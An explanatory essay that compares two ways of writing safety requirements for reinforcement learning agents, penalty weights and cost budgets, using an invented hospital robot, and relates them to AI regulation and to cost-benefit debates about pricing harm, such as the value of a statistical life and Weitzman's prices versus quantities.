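# Cost Budgets as Safety Requirements for Learning Systems: What They Tell Stakeholders and Regulators

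## Two ways to write a safety requirement for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have used it for board games, video games and the control of complicated robots. Because the agent works out its own way of doing the task, nobody specifies its exact behaviour in advance, and anyone who wants it to be safe has to express that requirement in numbers that the training can use.

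Engineers commonly write a safety requirement in one of two ways. They either subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each unsafe event, or set a limit on unsafe events and let the agent earn as much reward as it can within that limit. The two forms are closely related mathematically, but a hospital manager, a patient or a regulator would see a very different number in each case, and it is not at all obvious that either number would mean much to them.

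### Learning from reward

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that most of these algorithms share. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and then observes the new state and a reward. It uses this record to revise its policy, the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The agent is never told which action was right, and the reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, as in chess, where the winner is known only at the end of the game. The agent also has to try unfamiliar actions to learn whether they work well, so an agent that learns in the real world will try some harmful ones.

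Training usually runs in episodes, each of which is one run of the task from start to finish. The agent tries to maximize the total reward over the whole episode (*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, 2026), and it improves its policy from one episode to the next. The expected total reward per episode, usually written J_r, is the average total reward over all the ways an episode might go.

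A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines and samples. Each delivery trip is an episode and lasts ten minutes, so the robot makes six trips an hour. It earns 1 point for a prompt delivery and a little less for a slow one. If the robot learns from this reward alone, it will settle on the fastest route, even if that route crosses a crowded waiting area where it bumps into people.

To account for the bumps, the engineer adds a cost function, which assigns a number to each step according to whether something unsafe happened. For the invented robot, the function assigns 1 to each contact with a person and 0 to everything else. The total over a trip is then the number of contacts, and its expected value is J_c.

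Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built simulated test environments on the same plan. Robots in these environments reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among fragile vases and moving obstacles, and by default any step with an unsafe interaction incurs a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues want engineers to keep the reward and the cost separate, partly because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot's job is, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

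### A price per contact or a limit on contacts

The simplest way to use the cost is to subtract it. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

J_r − wJ_c

where w is the penalty weight, the amount taken off the reward for each unit of cost. If w is 5, one contact cancels out five prompt deliveries.

Suppose the invented robot has only two routes. The quick one earns 1.00 point per trip and leads to 0.03 contacts per trip. The back corridor earns 0.86 points and leads to 0.002 contacts. With a weight of 2, the quick route scores 0.94 after the penalty and the back corridor about 0.86, so the robot goes through the waiting area. With a weight of 10, the scores are 0.70 and 0.84, so it takes the back corridor. The robot switches routes at a weight of 5. Nobody could work out that threshold from the weight alone, because it also depends on the floor plan, how the engineer scored slow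 deliveries, and how many people are standing around.

Ray and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that there is no way to check before training which weight corresponds to the level of safety someone wants. If the weight is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how often guessed weights fail. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights per requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination. With the marker requirement alone, every weight satisfied it. When they added the terrain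 requirement, two of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did its job well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid might have found a few that worked, but each guess requires a full training run.

The alternative is to maximise J_r subject to

J_c ≤ d

where d is the cost budget, the upper limit on expected total cost per episode. For the invented robot the budget is 0.01 contacts per trip. That is one contact in a hundred trips on average, or about one in every seventeen hours of running. Assume also that 1 contact in 1,000 causes a serious injury. A robot that just meets its budget then causes one serious injury in 100,000 trips, on average.

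The standard model behind this form is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process has five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action;
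- a reward function;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit that a person sets. The policies that stay within every limit form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest expected reward. A policy that exceeds any limit is excluded, however much reward it earns.

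What a budget means depends on whether the discount factor applies to costs as well as rewards. If it does, the total is no longer a count. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a contact at the hundredth step adds only 0.37. Ray and colleagues add costs up without discounting, and the robot example follows them, so the budget of 0.01 means an average of 0.01 contacts per trip. Researchers also limit other quantities, such as the probability that an episode's cost passes some amount (a chance constraint) or the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes (conditional value at risk). Limits on the expected total are still common. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) counts a policy as safe if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25 per episode.

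### How training finds the weight

A popular family of algorithms for meeting a budget does so by way of a penalty weight after all. In a Lagrangian method the weight, now called the multiplier and written λ, changes during training. The agent trains for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm then estimates J_c under the current policy and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

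Here α is a step size that the engineer chooses. When the agent is over budget, the multiplier rises, which increases the penalty for unsafe events. The multiplier falls when the agent is under budget, so the agent can focus more on the task. The floor at zero prevents the penalty from becoming a bonus for contacts.

In the invented hospital, the multiplier λ starts at 0 and α is 50. The robot first takes the quick route, which is 0.02 contacts per trip over budget, so λ rises by 1 after each round of training. Once λ passes 5, the robot switches to the back corridor. Contacts are then 0.008 per trip below budget, so λ falls by 0.4 a round until it drops under 5 and the robot returns to the quick route. In the long run, the robot spends two rounds in seven on the quick route and averages exactly the budgeted 0.01 contacts per trip.

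The two forms are closely linked. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the Lagrangian method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. Someone who states a budget leaves the algorithm to find the weight, which at the solution measures roughly how much reward the agent would gain from a slightly larger budget. Someone who states a weight instead learns how many contacts it allows only after training.

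The two ways of writing the requirement are not quite interchangeable, however. At a weight of exactly 5, the two routes and every mixture of them tie, so no weight singles out the mixture that uses the quick route on two trips in seven. The budget does, because that mixture earns 0.90 points per trip, the most available at 0.01 contacts. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise in this way. The problem can be worse for models such as neural networks. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. Every fixed weight pushes the answer to one end of the range, and none reaches the correct point in between.

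The hospital robot's switching between routes is a simplified version of a real problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the cost tends to overshoot the limit and then oscillate, because the plain update reacts only to accumulated violations. They damped the oscillation with a controller from industrial engineering that also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) offers another controller for the same purpose. Oscillation would be serious for a robot that learned on real wards, because the robot could break its budget many times before training finished. It could also cause harm after training, because an engineer who stopped the invented robot's training at the wrong moment would deploy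 a robot that takes the quick route, with three times the permitted rate of contact.

By the end of training, the method mostly gets near the limit, but it earns much less reward. Ray and colleagues compared algorithms in 18 cluttered environments, with an algorithm that ignored safety as the baseline. The Lagrangian version of that algorithm cut the average excess over the budget to 2.6% of the baseline's and earned only 24% of the baseline's reward. A rival method that recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update kept 78% of the reward but left 59% of the excess.

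### Who has to read the number

Engineers can work with either form, though the budget may save them some labour. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%, and tried the same 20 values first as fixed penalties and then as step sizes for the multiplier. No penalty landed on the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. (They concede that a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked.)

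*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard starts from the observation that a naive user does not need the same understanding of a robot as a repair engineer, and it sets separate levels of transparency for users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

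The operator, here the hospital manager who decides whether the robot may run during visiting hours, needs a figure to compare with the incident log. A budget of 0.01 works reasonably well because it allows ten contacts in a thousand trips, so if the log shows fifty, something is wrong. The manager can't compare a weight of 5 with the log in this way.

Patients and visitors are in a different position because they didn't choose the robot and see only a few of its trips. Winfield and colleagues want the public to understand such machines well enough to share space with them and debate which ones are acceptable. Contacts per trip is a poor unit for that debate because a visitor would rather know the chance of getting hurt. Calculating that chance from the budget requires the assumption that 1 contact in 1,000 does serious harm, which somebody has to justify.

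A regulator needs a threshold set before the test and evidence that the system met it. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers must test systems that the Act classes as high-risk against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. A budget can serve as such a threshold, unlike a penalty weight, although the article leaves the choice of threshold open. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028.

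The same article requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with a budget alone, because an agent that maximises reward will use its whole budget whenever doing so earns more. Ray and colleagues see little harm in that because, in their view, a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, past which reducing cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and the limit marks that point. Whether 0.01 contacts per trip is such a point for a hospital is a separate question.

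People who agree on the mathematics can still disagree about what the specification should contain. Some would state a cap, because anyone can compare it with what happened. Others would state a penalty for each unit of harm, because safety always requires giving up something else of value and a penalty makes that trade-off explicit. A third group would state a cap and add a duty to keep reducing risk below it for as long as the effort is reasonable. Others distrust any such number, because the cost function behind it may leave out the harm that matters most.

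## The case for stating a budget

In 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed that researchers adopt constraints as the standard way to write safety requirements for learning agents. They start from ordinary safety engineering, where a system is made safe by keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. Engineers usually express this as a limit. A crane, for example, has a maximum load rather than a fee for each excess tonne.

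### Why nobody can look up the right weight

The invented hospital robot shows why Ray and colleagues say that nobody can check a weight before training. Its switching point of 5 is the reward it loses in the back corridor, divided by the contacts it avoids there:

(1.00 − 0.86) / (0.03 − 0.002) = 5

The four numbers on the left describe how the finished routes perform, which engineers normally learn only by training the system. Even an engineer who already had them could not use them to choose a weight that gives the 0.01 contacts per trip the hospital wants, because every weight below 5 gives 0.03 and every weight above 5 gives 0.002.

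OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post by the same three researchers, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the engineer fixes the fine at the start and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable.

Very large penalties don't reliably prevent unsafe behavior. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent facing a penalty of 100 per collision may still collide, because it expects more reward elsewhere or because it misjudges the value of situations it has rarely seen. Large penalties can also make an agent too cautious to do its task. In a simulated island task described in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), agents penalized for early failures learned to stay out of the water and never completed the task.

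Still, an engineer can always train, look at the result and adjust the weight. Ramirez and colleagues did this for a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero, and got acceptably close on the seventh training run. Seven runs is a nuisance, but many teams could manage it. If every safety problem had one requirement and one weight, this argument for budgets would mostly be about saving computer time.

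### What happens with several requirements

Finding weights that work gets much harder when requirements interact. In grid searches by Roy and colleagues, two of 49 pairs of weights worked for two requirements, and none of 343 combinations worked for three. They did the work at the video game company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways. Each training run lasted 3 million steps, and they evaluated every finished agent over 1,000 episodes.

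Looking at the marker barely interferes with walking to the goal, but the forbidden terrain, lava, is often in the way. The two pairs of weights that worked for both requirements were 0.10 with 2.0, and 0.25 with 1.0. Combining 0.25 with 2.0 did not work, although each weight had worked in one of the other pairs. So an engineer can't choose the weight for each requirement separately.

These counts partly reflect luck, since each combination was trained only once, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge can reduce the work. But each added requirement makes the grid seven times larger, and a real robot could easily have ten requirements.

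### Turning a threshold into a share of time

A budget can be as hard to interpret as a weight. If the cost function adds up arbitrary quantities, a limit of 25 means nothing to anyone who hasn't seen typical totals. Roy and colleagues admit this, citing researchers who had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what range of costs to expect before they could choose a limit.

Their remedy is to allow only cost functions that equal 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. The expected value of such a quantity is simply the probability that the behaviour occurs. Over an episode with steps 0 to T and discount factor γ, the expected total cost is therefore

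J_c = Σ γᵗ Pr(behaviour at step t)

Let Z be the sum of the discount weights, Σ γᵗ, over the same steps. Dividing both sides of the requirement J_c ≤ d by Z gives

Σ (γᵗ/Z) Pr(behaviour at step t) ≤ d/Z

The fractions γᵗ/Z add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of probabilities. It is the probability that the agent shows the behaviour at a randomly chosen step, where earlier steps are more likely to be chosen. Without discounting, all steps are equally likely to be chosen, and the left side is the expected share of the episode's steps on which the behaviour occurs. A designer can then choose the normalised threshold d/Z directly as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.01 for "in lava at most 1% of the time".

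Discounting would invalidate this reading. With a factor of 0.9, which Roy and colleagues used in their smaller environment, the first ten steps of a long episode carry about 65% of the weight. They avoid this problem by averaging the 0s and 1s over a batch of recent steps without discounting. The 0/1 form also makes it easy to require a behaviour, not just forbid one, because requiring an agent to look at the marker at least 90% of the time is the same as limiting the time it spends not looking to 10%.

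A share of time suits lasting conditions, such as standing in lava or driving too fast, better than brief, rare events. If the invented robot acted once a second and each contact lasted a second, its budget of 0.01 contacts per ten-minute trip would become a threshold of about 0.000017, which most people would find harder to picture than one contact in a hundred trips.

Roy and colleagues then trained agents with thresholds and let the algorithm find the weights. Each of five requirements (the original three, a speed limit and a cap on time spent off the ground) worked on its own. With all five together, the agent satisfied every one but failed completely at reaching the goal. It had found a trivial way to behave that broke no rules, and could not improve from there without breaking some. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of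 episodes. The agent then met the other five and reached its goal. In a larger game world, an agent with four of the behavioural requirements and a success requirement of 80% also learned to do the task within its limits.

This is good evidence that designers can state several thresholds and get what they asked for, at least in a simulator. It also shows that they may have to specify a minimum level of usefulness as well as safety thresholds. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) go further and replace the reward function entirely. They taught a robot with six wheels and telescopic legs to stand up by stating the whole task as inequalities, which they consider easier to interpret than hand-tuned reward weights. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, however, Roy (2024) concludes that specification has no universal solution and that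 the right tool depends on the application.

### Keeping safety apart from the task

Suppose the hospital's pharmacy complains about slow deliveries, and the engineer responds by doubling the points the robot earns for each delivery. The two routes now earn 2.00 and 1.72 points, and the weight at which the robot changes route rises from 5 to 10. A weight of 8, which used to keep the robot in the back corridor, now sends it through the waiting area on every trip, with three times the contacts the hospital meant to allow, although nobody changed the safety setting. A budget of 0.01 contacts per trip would still allow the quick route on only two trips in seven.

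Ray and colleagues argue that engineers should specify safety separately from the task. They object to any method that judges safety by the reward alone, including methods that limit how much the reward varies or keep it above some minimum, because a system can then score well while behaving unsafely.

Separation also makes it harder to weaken a requirement unnoticed. Ramirez and colleagues point out that an engineer who lowers a penalty weight appears to be doing routine tuning, even if the change lets the system cause more harm. Raising a stated limit, by contrast, visibly changes the requirement. The hospital manager can ask why the budget went from 0.01 to 0.02, but would probably never hear that a weight went from 8 to 6. Ramirez and colleagues also note that a stated level is a claim about the system that is either true or false, so outsiders can check and contest it. OpenAI suggested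 in 2019 that governments might eventually use such measurements in safety standards.

### Whether safety has a saturation point

Ray and colleagues' last reason for preferring a limit is that they think most safety requirements have a saturation point, beyond which the system is already safe enough. A limit can be set at that point, while a weight keeps rewarding the agent for going beyond it. With a weight of 10, the invented robot earns 0.86 points per trip, compared with 0.90 under the budget. If 0.01 contacts per trip is safe enough, using the weight wastes 0.04 points per trip.

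The weakest part of the case seems to be the assumption that going further below the budget adds no safety. This works well for a battery reserve, where a robot that gets home with 20% charge is no safer than one that gets home with 15%. It is much less plausible for harm to people. Reducing contacts from 0.01 to 0.002 per trip means eight fewer people are bumped in every thousand trips.

Ray and colleagues' way of scoring algorithms is also hard to reconcile with saturation. They measure safety during training by counting every unit of cost, including cost below the limit, on the grounds that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. By that reasoning, going from 0.01 contacts to 0.002 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.03 to 0.022. A hospital may still have good reasons to stop at 0.01, such as getting medicine to patients promptly, but then the budget is a compromise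 between safety and speed rather than a point below which safety stops improving.

### If the cost function is wrong

Ray and colleagues also address an objection from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Designers often write reward functions that look right but produce bad behaviour. A constraint needs a cost function, which designers can get wrong in the same way, so critics say that constrained learning only moves the alignment problem there. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, made a related complaint in VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools*. He called the approach behind Safety Gym "wishful thinking", and his first worry was that "you need a lot of rules".

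Ray and colleagues say that constraints can be combined with the methods alignment researchers prefer, which learn a reward function from human judgements or demonstrations. Engineers could learn a cost function the same way. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that separating what a system should do from what it should avoid makes safety rules easier to learn and to reuse in other tasks.

The reply shows that the two approaches are compatible, but not that constraints reduce the number of mistakes. Ray and colleagues offered the benefits as conjectures, and their benchmark uses hand-written cost functions.

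However, the objection is not a reason to prefer a penalty weight, because a weight multiplies the same cost function. If the hypothetical robot's function counts contacts but ignores a trolley left across a fire exit, neither the weight nor the budget accounts for the trolley. The budget may mislead the public more, since people could easily read "0.01 contacts per trip" as covering everything the robot might do wrong.

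### If the agent misses its budget

A trained agent can violate J_c ≤ d even when the constraint is in its specification. In the 2019 benchmark, Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 units of cost per episode of 1,000 steps. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that recalculates its penalty at every update, exceeded the limit in nearly all environments. With the four-legged robot, its average excess was slightly larger than that of the baseline, which was trained without a cost constraint. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors. The Lagrangian version of the baseline had almost no excess with that robot, but its average reward rounded to zero.

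These results are old, and Ray and colleagues warned that their tuning did not show any method at its best. Newer results are better, but some methods still exceed the limit. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) tested a dozen methods on nine tasks from the benchmark's successor, again with a limit of 25. CPO averaged a cost of 33.3 on a task where a simulated car presses buttons and 26.9 on one where a simpler robot travels to goals. The Lagrangian baseline averaged 25.8 and 22.0 on the same tasks and finished over the limit on four of the nine, mostly by small margins. The paper's own method, which makes gentler corrections where cost responds sharply to changes in the policy, stayed under 25 on all nine.

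A budget is a target, and somebody has to measure whether the agent met it. But if the limit is 25 and the measured cost is 33.3, anyone can see that the agent failed and by how much. An agent trained with a fixed weight of 8 might cause just as much harm without missing any stated target.

### Whether the budget should be zero

Recent researchers mostly accept constraints as the right form for strict safety requirements. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) agree in *SB-TRPO*, but they object to a positive limit where any cost at all means a catastrophe. They think a positive limit is fine for machine wear or battery use. In catastrophic cases, they say, a limit of 25 is really a setting that researchers tune to make their algorithms work. They want the probability of any unsafe event in an episode to be zero. Requiring an expected cost of zero guarantees this because costs are never negative,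 so existing algorithms can at least attempt it.

In tests of existing methods, loosening the limit from 0 to 15 made agents markedly less safe on easier tasks and earned them little extra reward. On harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but safety clearly declined.

But no method reached zero violations on the hard tasks. With Wagner and colleagues' own method, a simulated car driving to goals among hazards completed only 66% of its episodes without a violation, and they recommend adding separate safeguards when the system is in use. A regulator who read only the car's specification would see a requirement of zero and would not learn that about a third of episodes had violations. In the invented hospital, even the back corridor leads to 0.002 contacts per trip, so a budget of zero rules out both routes and the robot makes no deliveries. That might be the right decision if contacts were usually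 serious, but it is harder to defend when 999 in 1,000 do no serious harm and patients are waiting for their medicine.

Ramirez and colleagues argue strongly for constraints, but only for requirements that are non-negotiable. They think a penalty may fit better when people merely want less of something, with no clear cut-off, because a hard limit would draw a sharper line than the problem contains. Ray and colleagues' rule for comparing agents, for example, ranks every agent over the limit below every agent within it, so a robot with 0.0101 contacts per trip and excellent deliveries would rank below one with 0.0099 that delivered almost nothing.

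## The case for stating a price on harm

A cost-benefit analyst would ask how much harm the extra contacts do, and whether the deliveries are worth it, before deciding whether to rule out a robot that is slightly over its budget. On this view, a safety requirement should set a value on avoiding a harm, and the amount of harm that remains should follow from that value.

Ray and colleagues object that nobody can check a weight before training. The analyst replies that people should not settle on a level of safety until they know what they would have to give up to reach it. The weight is set first, from a judgement about how bad a contact is, and training then determines how many contacts are worth avoiding.

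### Every binding cap has a price

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends stating a price on harm in *Your Money or Your Life*, a New Republic review of Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling's *Priceless*, a book against cost-benefit analysis. He points out that no regulator tries to remove all carbon monoxide from the air, because that would mean giving up the internal combustion engine. Wherever regulators stop short of that, they have decided that avoiding the next death would cost too much. Sunstein thinks they should tell the public what cost they consider too high.

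He gives the example of arsenic in drinking water. Suppose a limit of 3 parts per billion costs $900 million a year and prevents five deaths compared with a limit of 10. Anyone who supports the stricter limit on those grounds is willing to spend $180 million per death avoided, even if they have not calculated that figure.

A cost budget also implies a price if it is binding, meaning that the agent would earn more without it. This is called the budget's shadow price, and for the invented hospital robot it is 5 points per contact. If the hospital values a point at $4, then by choosing a budget of 0.01 contacts per trip, it has declined to spend $20 to avoid one more contact. Since 1 contact in 1,000 causes a serious injury, it has also declined to spend $20,000 to avoid a serious injury, a figure few hospital managers would approve if they saw it written down.

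If the manager decided instead that avoiding a serious injury was worth $500,000, each contact would cost $500, or 125 points. The engineer could set that weight without knowing the floor plan, and the robot would always take the back corridor. This works only if the points measure something real. Many reward functions use arbitrary points, which makes a weight of 125 no easier to defend than a weight of 5.

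### The value of a statistical life

Government agencies that price harm usually start with the value of a statistical life. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, in a Federal Register notice (2026), describes it as a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. It does not measure how much money a person would accept in exchange for their life.

Economists often estimate it from wages. In the studies that Sunstein describes, American workers who faced an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a given year earned about $61 more on average. Among 100,000 such workers, one death is expected each year, and together they receive

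100,000 × $61 = $6.1 million

for bearing the risk. The Environmental Protection Agency used that figure at the time. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026, is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects inflation and rising real incomes. At $14.2 million, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth $142 per person.

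Putting a price on harm can justify stricter rules as well as looser ones. Sunstein notes that cost-benefit studies strongly supported taking lead out of petrol. John Graham, who from 2001 to 2006 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, writes in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that cost-benefit analysis helped to advance life-saving rules, especially in an administration friendly to business.

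### How much unstated prices vary

If nobody states a price, different decisions are likely to imply very different ones. The best-known evidence comes from Tengs and colleagues, in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), who collected published analyses of 587 ways to prevent premature death in the United States. For each one they calculated the net cost per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life. The medians were:

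| Type of intervention | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All | $42,000 |

In a follow-up study of 185 of these measures, Tengs and Graham estimated that the country could save about 60,200 more people a year by spending the same money where it saved the most lives. One inefficient measure, according to Tengs's summary for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank, was controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life per decade.

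These findings are weaker than they look, although they became a standard argument for pricing harm. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked which measures had been adopted. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study, the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11. The most expensive item in the first study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at a supposed $99 billion per year of life, had never reached the proposal stage. Money that was never spent on such measures cannot be moved to better uses. Heinzerling also objects that the calculations count only lives, although many environmental rules also prevent illness and protect ecosystems.

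Regulators had often rejected the expensive measures because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits, so they were less inconsistent than the medians suggest. The 1995 figures are still good evidence that proposals differ enormously in what they achieve per dollar. Someone who sets safety limits by intuition, for robots or anything else, could easily miss a difference that large.

### Price or cap when the cost is uncertain

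A hospital that knew exactly what it would cost to avoid each contact could get the same result with a price or a cap, apart from ties like the one at a weight of 5. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which is better when the person setting the rule doesn't know the cost.

Suppose the engineer of the invented robot must choose between a weight of 10 and a budget of 0.01 before training, and has misjudged the back corridor. If the corridor is slow and earns only 0.58 points per trip, the robot gives up 15 points for each contact it avoids. The robot with the budget still averages 0.01 contacts per trip, but the hospital gets slower deliveries. The robot with the weight takes the quick route every time, because 15 exceeds its weight of 10, and causes 0.03 contacts per trip.

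If the corridor is nearly as fast as the waiting area and earns 0.972 points, a robot gives up just 1 point for each contact it avoids. The robot with the weight then always uses the corridor, with 0.002 contacts per trip. The robot with the budget still takes two trips in seven through the waiting area, because that earns slightly more and the budget allows it.

A cap therefore fixes the harm and lets the price vary, while a price fixes what the hospital will give up and lets the harm vary. To compare the two, Weitzman treats safety as a good that has a benefit B and a cost C, both of which depend on how much of it there is. A cap orders the amount that looks best on average. A price lets whoever carries out the rule choose the amount after learning the true cost. The advantage of the price over the cap is then approximately

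Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

where

- Δ is the expected benefit minus cost under the best price, less the same quantity under the best cap;
- σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of safety, as the rule-maker sees it beforehand;
- C″ is how quickly the marginal cost rises as the amount of safety increases, a positive number;
- B″ is how quickly the marginal benefit changes as the amount of safety increases, usually a negative number because each further unit helps less.

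The formula combines a gain and a loss. Under a price, people buy more safety when it turns out to be cheap and less when it turns out to be expensive, which produces an average gain of σ²/(2C″). But the amount of safety becomes unpredictable, and if a shortfall does more damage than an equal surplus does good, this produces an average loss of −B″σ²/(2C″²).

If σ² = 1 and C″ = 2, the gain is 0.25. With B″ = −1, the loss is 0.125 and Δ = 0.125, so the price is better. With B″ = −6, the loss is 0.75 and Δ = −0.5, so the cap is better. The price is better whenever the marginal cost of safety rises faster than its marginal benefit falls.

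### What the formula means for a trained agent

With B″ = −1, harm adds up fairly steadily, so the hundredth contact is about as bad as the tenth, as with bumps to separate visitors. A designer should then choose a penalty weight that reflects the harm and let training determine how many contacts are worth avoiding.

With B″ = −6, harm gets sharply worse past some point. Weitzman mentions the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft, where too few would be a disaster and any extra would be useless. A robot that must return to its charger before its battery dies has a similar threshold, so its designer should set a budget. Ray and colleagues' saturation point is also such a threshold, so the formula supports their preference for limits wherever one exists. It gives much less support to a limit on contacts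 with people, where a saturation point is implausible.

However, Weitzman thought that a price could be disastrous in more situations than a cap could, and he found little in economic theory to justify his colleagues' general preference for prices. The danger is greatest when the marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small error in the price then greatly changes the amount of safety. The marginal cost is completely flat between the invented robot's two routes, which is why the robot switches abruptly at a weight of 5. A small error around that weight matters little if every contact does equal harm, since the two routes are almost equally good there, but it would matter a lot if the hospital could not tolerate the quick route's rate of contact.

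Prices do better when one rule covers many separate places. Suppose several hospitals use the robot and their costs of avoiding contacts are independent. A single price leads hospitals with wide, empty corridors to avoid more contacts and cramped ones to avoid fewer, and the unpredictable variations partly cancel out in the total. In Weitzman's extension of the formula, the loss from unpredictability is divided by the number of producers if their costs are independent and similar. In the case with B″ = −6, four hospitals would reduce that loss from 0.75 to about 0.19, less than the gain of 0.25, so the price would be the better choice. This assumes that only the total number of contacts matters, and patients in the cramped hospitals might object because fewer contacts are avoided there.

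The analogy with training is loose. Weitzman's planners have to live with their choice for a while, and he says the question loses its importance if they can keep adjusting. An engineer with a good simulator can almost do that by training at several weights and checking the results before any robot reaches a ward. Once the robot is at work and has stopped learning, it doesn't respond to a price or a cap. If building work slows the back corridor, the robot keeps using its old routes until someone retrains it.

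The formula also assumes smooth curves, compliant producers and independent uncertainties about costs and benefits. But trained agents often miss their budgets, and costs and benefits can easily move together. On a crowded day, for instance, contacts may be both harder to avoid and more dangerous. Weitzman shows that this kind of correlation favours the cap, because under a price the robot would avoid fewer contacts when avoiding them mattered most.

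### Whether anyone can price the harm

Ackerman and Heinzerling doubt that wages show what people think their safety is worth, because workers often know little about the risks of their jobs or have no better job to go to. By some estimates, the value of a unionised worker's life is more than twice that of a non-unionised worker's, and white workers receive much more for taking risks than African American workers do. The wage studies also leave out what people would pay to protect their children and friends. Sunstein concedes in The New Republic that a single figure for every life is crude, but he wants to improve the figures rather than abandon them.

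A hospital that can't say how bad a contact is will struggle to set a price, but it also has no good basis for choosing a budget of 0.01 over 0.002. Weitzman argues that choosing the right budget takes exactly the same information as choosing the right price. In his basic model, uncertainty about the benefit of safety doesn't affect which method is better, because it hurts both equally.

US agencies have recently changed the dollar values they assign to deaths, which shows how unsettled the figures are. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued reductions in children's risk of death at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million per statistical life. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to a single value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice, the commission objected that the evidence came from only a few surveys, some of them of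 parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value of reducing a person's risk would halve on their eighteenth birthday. A hospital whose robot shared a corridor with a children's ward would also have to decide whether to use a higher value for children.

The Environmental Protection Agency went further in January 2026, announcing in its economic analysis of new limits for gas turbines that it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it had more confidence in its models (EPA, 2026). It said past estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision". It still reports emissions in tons and companies' costs in dollars. The turbine analysis estimates a net saving of $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate, but gives no dollar figure for health effects to compare with it.

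Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, calls this a major break from precedent. Economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute, argue that counting only companies' costs makes the assessment unbalanced. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for valuing risks to life, told Planet Detroit that valuing expected lives saved at zero was "unprecedented". An EPA spokesperson replied, according to Good Morning America, that the agency still considers and values health effects even if it doesn't express them in money.

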